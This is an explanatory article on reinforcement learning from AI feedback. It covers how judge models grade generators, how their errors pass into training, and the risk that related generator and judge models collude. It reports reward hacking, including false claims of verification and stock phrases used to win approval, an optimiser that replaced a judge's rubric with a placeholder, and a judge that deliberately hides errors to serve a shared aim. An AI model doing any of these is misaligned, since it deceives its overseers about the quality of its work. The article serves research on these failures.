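# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and the risk that generator and evaluator models collude

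## Human raters, AI raters and the ways a judge can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using grades that an AI model gives its answers. The model learns to give more of the kinds of answer that get high grades. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people grade the answers. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and the model that grades them is the judge. "Evaluator" means any grader, human or AI. The generator and judge can come from different companies, be two copies of one model, or be a single model in two roles. Safety researchers worry when the two are closely related, because a judge that passes its generator's bad answers, for whatever reason, trains the generator to produce more of them.

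### What a language model learns, and when

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model learns facts and grammar and gains some ability to reason, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as many documents do. Developers then fine-tune it on good example answers, which teach it to follow instructions and keep to a format.

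Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that a model could copy. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The training stage after imitation therefore uses comparisons.

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater picked. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, the older model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater picked GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't record the reason, which could have been the name, the advice or just the longer reply.

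Often there is no right answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Raters can also score a single answer, say four out of five, but Lambert notes that almost everyone trains on the pairwise choices and keeps the scores as supplementary data. Either way, the label records the rater's preference, which can be for the wrong answer if the rater overlooked a mistake.

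In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers, following written instructions from the developer. The developer uses their labels to train a reward model that can give any answer a numerical score. The generator then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People never see most of the answers the generator learns from. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the labels or scores the answers directly.

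### Why developers replace the raters

The plainest reason to use AI raters is that they cost less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with an AI rater at the time, even with the model queried twice to swap the order of the summaries. The gap has since widened. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at under a cent.

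Human labelling is also slow to set up. A typical contract costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while still working out its goals and methods. A team using an AI judge can simply rerun the labelling when it changes its instructions.

People can't grade some answers in any reasonable time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens. Automatic checks can do only part of the grading. Unit tests, for example, can show that a program passes, but not that anyone will be able to maintain it. The team expects developers to use each generation of AI systems to grade the training of the next, while people design the rules and audit the results.

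Cheap AI labels mostly worked on the tasks that Lee and colleagues tried. When human evaluators compared summaries from a model trained with AI feedback and one trained with human feedback, they picked each about half the time. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert suggests that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased.

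Calling human raters "low bias" is a bit generous. When Lee and colleagues adjusted their summary results for length, the AI-feedback model's win rate over its own starting point fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-feedback model's fell from 73% to 61%. They describe the adjustment as rough, but it suggests that a good part of what the evaluators rewarded was longer text. Still, human raters disagree with one another, so some of their mistakes cancel. An AI judge applies the same quirks to every label, which means a generator can learn them.

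### True positives and false positives

Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The price goes up to $100 and then down to $75. A generator makes ten attempts to work out the final price. Six give $75, and the other four give $80 on the grounds that a 25% rise and a 25% cut cancel out.

The judge accepts five of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of right answers it accepts, is 5/6, or 83%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 1/4, or 25%. Eight of its ten verdicts are correct, so its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so a judge that accepts all six right answers and two of the four wrong ones also scores 80%, even though its false-positive rate is 50%.

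Training depends on the gap between the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, here 58 percentage points. The algorithm compares attempts with one another and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that when a judge's errors are random, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to this gap. A judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero, so the generator learns nothing from it. If the gap is negative, training makes the generator worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition maths problems, a gap of about 50 points.

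All of this assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that the judge accepted the one wrong answer because it ended with a claim to have verified the result by working backwards. The generator can add that claim to any answer. Once training has led it to do so for every wrong answer, the false-positive rate can climb from 25% towards 100% without any change in the judge. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that exploitability affects the outcome of training more than the initial error rate does. A low false-positive rate before training is therefore only weak evidence that the judge will remain reliable during training.

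### One wrong answer, four explanations

The judge gave full marks to the wrong answer, in which the coat costs $80, the two changes cancel, and working backwards has supposedly verified the result. There are at least four possible explanations for the judge's mistake, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which applies.

One possible explanation is that the generator has found a weakness in the judge. Earlier in training, answers that claimed to have been verified happened to score better than answers that didn't, so the generator learned to add the claim whether or not it had verified anything. This is called judge exploitation, judge hacking or reward hacking. It can develop through trial and error with rewards, without the generator planning it or modeling how the judge works.

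Alternatively, the judge may favour text that resembles its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, describe self-preference as judges preferring their own answers to those of other models or people, and note that leading models can recognise their own outputs even without labels. This preference isn't always a fault, because a model that is usually right will usually be right to choose its own answer. It becomes a bias when the score is higher than the answer's quality warrants, as it is when the judge gives full marks for $80. Favouring models from the same developer or lineage is called family preference.

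The judge may instead share the generator's mistake. Many people have written that equal percentage increases and decreases cancel out, and both models may have learned this error. Such a judge would also give the coat's price as $80. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap is greatest when one model is both generator and judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that such a model may be most overconfident when judging the answers it produces most easily.

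The remaining possibility is collusion, in which the judge detects the error but deliberately hides it. The judge calculates $75 and identifies the generator's answer as wrong, but still awards full marks because the high score serves an aim the two models share. That aim might be to preserve some disposition of theirs that honest grading would train away.

In the table, a judge "knows" of the fault if its written reasoning or internal activity registers the error when the judge gives the score.

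| Explanation | What the judge knows | Whether the judge gains | What observation would tell this case from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge exploitation | Not that the answer is wrong; the claim of verification carried the score | No | Adding the same claim to other wrong answers raises their scores, whoever wrote them, and such claims multiply as training goes on |
| Self-preference | Perhaps that the text is its own or looks like it; not necessarily that the answer is wrong | No; the favour serves no aim | The score falls when someone rewords the answer and keeps its content, or the same mistake scores lower when an unrelated model makes it |
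| Shared error | Nothing of the fault; it has the same false belief | No | The judge gets $80 when it solves the problem itself, and passes the mistake in any wording and from any author |
| Collusion | That the answer is wrong | Yes; the score serves an aim it shares with the generator | The judge gets $75 by itself and flags the mistake when nothing depends on the verdict, but passes it when the score will shape the generator |

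Real cases will overlap more than the table's rows suggest. Exploitation develops in a generator during training, while a judge can have self-preference and shared error before training starts, so the problems can reinforce one another. If a judge favours its own style, a generator under training will tend to drift towards that style and so exploit the judge's self-preference. A remedy for one problem also may not fix another. Rewording an answer may hide its author, but it doesn't correct a false belief about percentages that the generator and judge share. A judge from another developer may not hold that belief but may still have exploitable weaknesses of its own.

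The column on gain also needs care, because the reward can rise without a shared aim. When the same parameters generate and judge answers, training can raise the reward through better answers or more lenient verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* describes how such a model can drift towards approving too much because the algorithm doesn't favour improvement over leniency. A judge can also detect a fault and pass the answer without colluding. If the instructions ask for marks on clarity alone, it may work out that the coat costs $75 and still be right to give a clear wrong answer full marks. To show collusion, an investigator needs evidence both that the judge detected the fault and that it shared an aim with the generator.

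Only this last case is collusion in the strict sense. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines collusion as "unauthorized or undisclosed cooperation between two or more LLMs" for improper benefit or to get around rules. A judge that is misled by a stock phrase or gets percentages wrong isn't cooperating with anyone. But writers on AI feedback often use the word for all four cases. Some also apply it to any judge that picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one, which is self-preference and may involve no aim. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use the word more strictly. They write that a judge gets "hacked" when a model fools it, and they keep "collude" for two models that argue before a judge and work together to deceive it, so the judge is not a party to the collusion.

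## How AI feedback is turned into a training signal

A judge's mistakes, whatever their cause, reach the generator through numerical scores. In the standard form of RLAIF, the generator writes two answers to a prompt and the judge compares them twice, once in each order. A reward model learns to predict the averaged verdicts, and the generator then trains on that model's scores, as in RLHF. Some of these steps weaken the judge's bias, and others amplify it.

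### From two answers to one label

A generator picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can give two different answers to the same prompt. The judge then gets its own prompt, which in Lee and colleagues' version contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the original text with both candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=".

Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. This keeps information about how strong the preference is, which a written verdict would lose. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, the rescaled probability for the first answer is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70.

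The wording of the prompt somewhat affects how often the judge agrees with human raters on summaries. Asking the judge to explain its thinking before choosing raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. The best prompt reached 78%, while human raters agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs of summaries. That comparison probably favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

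The order of the answers also affects the judge's preference. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, their largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%. The large judge favored the first position, while the smaller ones favored the second. The remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. If the judge prefers answer A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second, the label for A is 0.65.

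Averaging a judge's scores over both orders of the two answers works well against position bias. If a judge always gives 0.90 to the second answer, answer A gets 0.10 in one order and 0.90 in the other, which averages to an uninformative but harmless 0.50. Averaging does not correct a preference for long answers or a familiar style, because length and style stay with the answer when the order changes.

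### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn these labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Conversely, a preference of p implies a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). The label of 0.65 implies a difference of ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62. A label of 0.50 implies no difference, and a label of 0.99 implies a difference of about 4.6.

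The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. When a rater has simply picked a winner, training minimises

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

With a graded label p for answer A, and d standing for r(A) − r(B), the loss becomes

loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

For p = 0.65, the loss is lowest, at about 0.65, when the score gap d is 0.62. Scoring A three points ahead would give a loss of 1.10, which is higher than the 0.69 for scoring the two answers equally. If the label says only that A is better, without a probability, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the reward model to exaggerate a marginal preference.

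Only differences between scores are meaningful. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so one cannot tell from a reward of 2.3 alone whether an answer is good.

The reward model is also an imperfect copy of the judge, so it can inherit the judge's systematic preferences and add mistakes of its own. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels.

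### From scores to a changed generator

The generator now learns to earn reward without moving too far from where it started. Writing π for the generator under training and π₀ for the starting model, the algorithm maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) over answers the generator writes. It measures how much more likely those answers have become since training began. The constant β sets how strongly this change is penalized. Without such a penalty, training can more easily push the generator toward odd text that raises the score but not the quality.

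Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal generator multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales. For the two answers whose scores differ by 0.62, setting β to 1 raises the odds of writing A over B by a factor of 1.86, which matches the judge's own odds of 0.65/0.35. With β at 0.1, the odds rise nearly 500-fold. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward at 0.95 and the penalty at 0.05, which would multiply the odds by more than 100,000. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a judge that slightly favours a feature can still produce a generator that shows it almost every time.

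To move towards this solution, the algorithm raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the rest. Lee and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the signal for answer i is

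advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Four answers that score 8, 6, 5 and 5 have a mean of 6, so their advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. If the judge adds a point to all four, the mean also rises by a point and the advantages stay the same. If it adds a point only to the last, that answer's advantage rises from −1 to −0.25 and the other three each fall by 0.25. So a judge's overrating distorts this update only when it overrates some of the generator's answers more than others.

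Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses β ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) as the answer's score in the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on labelled pairs adjusts the generator directly. Any bias in the labels still passes to the generator.

### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from work at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 plain-English principles for each of two phases and called the collection a constitution.

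In the self-critique phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The same model is then told to say what was wrong with its answer, and then to rewrite it. It goes through this critique and rewrite four times per prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time. Bai and colleagues ran this on 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

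Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were still generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a rewrite without any critique worked about as well.

In the RLAIF phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, and a separate feedback model chooses between them using a randomly drawn principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the helpfulness signal still came entirely from human raters. People had also written the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

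In Bai and colleagues' experiments, labels that recorded the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than labels that recorded only its choice. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the reasoning settled on one answer and the probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.95, which implies a score difference of 2.9, became 0.60, which implies 0.4. Without the limit, the generator learned to give more extreme answers. Even with these precautions, too much training produced a model that responded to most hostile prompts by scolding users or telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

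Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the other model came from earlier work without that instruction, and probably favoured evasive answers. Some of the AI-trained model's advantage may therefore come from more up-to-date instructions. That is a real benefit of AI feedback, but it doesn't show that the AI rater had better judgement than people given the same instructions.

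### Direct scores and written rubrics

A reward model goes stale during training because it learns from the starting model's answers, and the generator's answers become less and less like those. Lee and colleagues tried dropping the reward model and having the judge mark every new answer from 1 to 10. They again used the judge's probabilities, this time to compute a weighted average of the marks. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a mark of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1.

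Direct scoring trains the generator on the judge's own scores rather than on those of a reward model that imitates the judge. It also requires running the judge on every training answer, which takes a lot of compute when the judge is very large. With a reward model, the judge only has to label the answer pairs once.

When a judge gives a single mark for overall quality, it has to decide what counts. A rubric breaks that decision into smaller ones. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules include listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. In another example, a prompt template has a model write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for content the answer should include and negative weights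 for common pitfalls. The judge checks each criterion, and the weighted total can serve as the reward.

Developers began using rubrics more in training in late 2024, as they looked for ways to extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. Lambert reports meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality. How well a rubric works depends heavily on its source. In the earlier coat example, a rubric based on a correct worked solution would list $75 as the final price, so even a judge that wrongly treats equal percentage changes as cancelling out could mark $80 as wrong. If a model that makes the same mistake wrote the rubric unaided, the rubric could list $80 as correct.

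### What the early comparisons found

Lee and colleagues ran the main test of whether AI labels can replace human ones. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had an AI judge label them again, and trained one generator on each set of labels. Their models came from Google's PaLM 2 family, which is now several generations old. In the main runs, the judge was the large model and the generator was the extra-small one. Human evaluators then ranked the generators' answers without ties.

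| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from an extra-small judge against the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by an extra-small judge against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

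For harmlessness, evaluators rated each answer separately. They judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human feedback and 88% for the one trained with AI feedback.

The runs with the extra-small judge matter most for the question of related models. This judge agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and it picked the same position in both orders more than half the time. A generator of the same size still improved a good deal by learning from it. Averaging over both orders probably helped, since it turns many of the judge's arbitrary choices into labels near 0.50. Evaluators preferred summaries from the direct-scoring run to those from the same-size reward-model run 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the direct judge and the starting generator were exactly the same model, but the judge stayed frozen while the generator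 learned, so this isn't evidence about a judge that is also updated.

These results show that a model can improve by learning from its own judgements, at least for a while and on tasks where people already find the judge's preferences reasonable. They don't show how much of the gain in the main runs came from the comparisons themselves and how much came from exposure to a larger model.

### How much comes from a stronger teacher

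Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined that problem in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They noticed that many open models were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback may only have been making up for the mediocre GPT-3.5 examples.

To check, they trained several open models, including ones from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on a fixed set of prompts. In one setup, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest, using DPO. In another, it imitated GPT-4's answers on all the prompts. Feedback helped the models that had started from GPT-3.5's answers, often raising their win rate against an older model by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 alone matched or beat the feedback pipeline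 for every model they tried. Once a model had imitated GPT-4 in the first stage, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude supplied both the answers and the feedback.

Their explanation is that feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the comparisons, so a judge's ability to recognise an excellent answer is of limited use if the generator never writes one. They simulated a choice among 100 actions, in which a teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of quality and a student's on the 40th. The student improved by learning from perfectly accurate comparisons of its own choices, but it still fell well short of a student that copied the teacher.

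GPT-4 both gave the feedback and did the final evaluation. Sharma and colleagues chose this to give AI feedback its best chance, since the generator would be trained on the preferences of the model that later evaluated it. But GPT-4 was also evaluating models that had learned to write like GPT-4. If it favours its own style, imitation would have had an advantage too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

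Lee and colleagues' results are also evidence against the claim that all the benefit comes from a better model. Their direct-scoring run on helpful dialogue used no better model, and human evaluators still preferred the result 66% of the time. The generator in that run also kept producing new answers for the judge to score, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The safer conclusion is that a large share of the published gains from AI feedback often comes from ordinary learning from a stronger model, and that this share shrinks when the generator and judge are about equally able.

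### When people prefer worse answers

Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) ran into another weakness of win rates in *HRLAIF*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model in Chinese and English with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Human evaluators then compared each answer with the starting model's answer and separately marked whether it was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

The two measures moved in opposite directions. Midway through training, the new model had a win ratio of 58.13% against the starting model, but the share of satisfactory answers had dropped from 62.92% to 58.33%, and it fell to 54.58% late in training. Most of the winning answers had already been satisfactory and became longer, more detailed and better laid out. In other answers, the extra detail introduced false statements and bad reasoning.

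Li and colleagues traced this to the judge. Its labels matched human checkers' on 78% of open questions, but only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. On the last two it was close to chance, and it tended to pick whichever answer was more detailed and attractive.

The paper's remedy, the "hybrid" method in its title, gives the judge the correct answer. The judge sorts the responses into right and wrong, every right response ranks above every wrong one, and the judge compares reasoning only among the right ones. Label accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice. The cost per prompt rose from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, compared with roughly ¥150 for human labels. The retrained model kept most of its win ratio, at 56.87%, and its share of satisfactory answers rose to 65%.

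The human test used only 240 prompts, so the drop from 62.92% to 58.33% is a difference of 11 answers, and the improvement is a difference of five. Automatic benchmarks provide more evidence of the drop. After 360 training steps, the average score across four of them fell from 47.26 to 39.42 with the basic method but held steady at 47.31 with the hybrid one. Better labels did not raise satisfaction on maths questions, which stayed at 25% throughout, and both versions got worse with enough further training.

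This makes Lee and colleagues' near-ties harder to interpret. Style matters a lot in summaries and friendly dialogue, and a win rate doesn't measure whether the winning answer was correct. If they had tested maths or multiple-choice questions, a judge of GPT-3.5's quality might have seemed a much poorer replacement for people.

### Who trains with AI judges now

Anthropic was an early adopter outside the research literature. Its *Claude's constitution* described the assistant Claude as trained with Constitutional AI, and presented written principles as easier to inspect and adjust than values implicit in large amounts of human feedback.

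By 2025 the judges had become much more capable. When xAI announced Grok 4.1 that November, it said it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to evaluate answers at scale for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which it described as non-verifiable. More generally, automatic checkers supply many of the rewards for maths and code, while AI judges supply them for qualities that no checker can measure, where mistakes are also harder to notice.

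The feedback can be a hint instead of a score. Lambert describes how Cursor used hints to train its Composer 2.5 coding model, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5. A model checks the generator's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The generator then learns to give each token the same probability without the hint as it does with the hint. If the hint were mistaken, the generator would learn the wrong probabilities for those tokens.

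The judge and the generator often seem to come from the same model family. Lambert says that laboratories commonly train a large model for internal use and have it produce answers, preference labels and checks for their other models. Several groups have released models built specially for judging, but these rarely appear in published training recipes because leading general-purpose models already judge well. When a company uses its own best general-purpose model as the judge, the generator will usually belong to the same family.

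People still do much of the work. NVIDIA trained its recent Nemotron models on a mix of AI feedback and human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI. Lambert cites research that got the best results by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. People are also still needed to create benchmarks and their ground-truth labels. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Exactly how the leading companies divide the work is harder to establish because, according to Lambert, their best practices are more opaque than the academic literature.

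## How a generator learns to exploit its judge

A generator can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes even when the judge never changes and has no information about the generator. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same score as a right one, so training reinforces both.

### Two ways to earn more reward

Take a judge that gives one point for an answer it accepts and nothing for one it rejects. If a is the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, then

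expected reward = a × true-positive rate + (1 − a) × false-positive rate.

Suppose the generator is right half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. If the generator improves until 60% of its answers are right, the reward rises to 0.60. If it instead stays at 50% but switches to wrong answers that the judge accepts 50% of the time, the reward rises to 0.65. The algorithm optimises only the reward, so in this case it favours the more convincing wrong answers.

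Those answers may also be easier to learn, because a false claim of verification takes only one sentence, while getting better at arithmetic takes more than learning to add a sentence. The false claim raises the reward most on hard problems, where the generator has more wrong answers that can benefit. If it raises the false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward rises by only 0.02 for a generator that is right 90% of the time, but by 0.18 for one that is right 10% of the time.

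Accuracy can fall as well as stop improving. If the judge's false-positive rate reaches 0.9 while its true-positive rate stays at 0.8, a generator that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.85 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.84, so becoming more accurate lowers the reward. Perhaps more often, right answers pick up the same stock phrases, the judge accepts nearly everything, and the reward no longer keeps the generator accurate.

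In an early measurement, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that with enough optimisation against a reward model, the score it gives keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. They called this overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score usually goes with a good answer. Further training moves the generator towards unusual text that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and for such text superficial features dominate the score.

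A trick can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation adapted from population genetics. Let s be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and g its reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of attempts. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(s/(1 − s)), then grow at a rate proportional to

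g × s × (1 − s).

For the same reward advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour grow about 25 times faster when half the answers show it than when 1% do. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain it, and the algorithm cannot reinforce it in the rest. The Beam developers found that a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its spread better than frequency alone. A short training run may therefore reveal little about which exploits a longer one will find.

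### When accuracy collapses and reward keeps rising

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied this on problems with known answers. They trained the generator, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without assistant training, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After each attempt, an evaluator model received the problem, the full solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" They call this a meta-question because the same wording works for every problem. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would reply "Yes". In the main runs, the generator was its own evaluator, using its current parameters, and it never had access to the correct answers.

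At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% across six runs, closely tracking that of a generator trained on the correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the evaluator made little difference.

Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the self-evaluation run and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

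A generator can learn to exploit a judge that is unrelated to it and doesn't change during training. Accuracy peaked and began to decline when the evaluator was a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 model, neither of them from the generator's family, as it also did under self-evaluation, where training changes the evaluator along with the generator.

Using several judges with different weaknesses may not stop the generator from exploiting them. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the generator itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

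This result is worse for ensembles than it may seem, because the reward averages logarithms, and a single evaluator that gave "Yes" a very low probability would have kept it low. If three evaluators give "Yes" a 90% probability and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 29%.

In another version, including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the problems helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

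Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. An evaluator that has the correct answer might give "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right solution and 0.1% for a wrong one, a difference of about 6.9 in the reward. On an ordinary prompt, a stock phrase that raises "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1. Their algorithm doesn't rescale rewards within each group, so a rare prompt with a large reward difference can have far more influence than a common one with a small difference.

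However, checking a solution's final answer against a known answer does not check its reasoning. In a further experiment, generators received the correct answer with each training problem, but a random answer from the dataset at test time. The generator rewarded for matching the correct answer had learned to justify whatever answer it was given, as had the one rewarded through the question "Is the answer correct?" A third generator, rewarded when its solution led logically from the question to the answer, scored over 80% despite the misleading answers.

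The models were small and the maths was easy, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere. Qualities such as tone have no correct answer to put in the prompt.

Which exploit develops can also depend on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model grade its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the grade as the reward. Across 60 runs, the results ranged from claims of humanlike feelings to strings of hyphenated nonsense, and in one run the model wrote that its answers were worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, but even runs with the same grading question, starting model and sequence of prompts could develop different exploits. Testing a judge against the exploit from one run may therefore not protect it in the next.

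### Learning a judge's favourite phrases

A generator can exploit a judge even when the generator's parameters stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that review contracts and software. In each, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the changes that improved the score.

One judge compared the system's explanation of a problem in a contract with a human reviewer's explanation, and it weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimising model changed the instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding contract problems didn't change.

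Wahi calls the gain "entirely lexical camouflage", which may be slightly too strong. A judge of this type had also failed at least one sound explanation because it lacked a stock phrase, so some of the gain could come from good explanations that now passed. Even so, a developer looking only at the score would have seen a large improvement in a system that was no better at finding problems.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. This judge rated software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings. The judge matched the reference exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but with the same instructions it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its results for those 15 were the same in both tests, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

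The drop from 80% to 51.9% mixes overfitting with any difference between human and model ratings. Senior engineers had rated only the 15 tuning directories. For the other 39, the reference ratings came from a model that Wahi had tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

Four rounds of tighter definitions and extra rules never raised agreement on the full set above its starting level of 46.3%. The only gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was five directories out of 54, based on single runs, so it is promising but not strong evidence.

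The optimising model could also exploit the software around the judge. In an early version, it replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder. Wahi's remedy is to let fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge, though some of the judge's biases have no mechanical check.

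### Models that pursue the grader's approval
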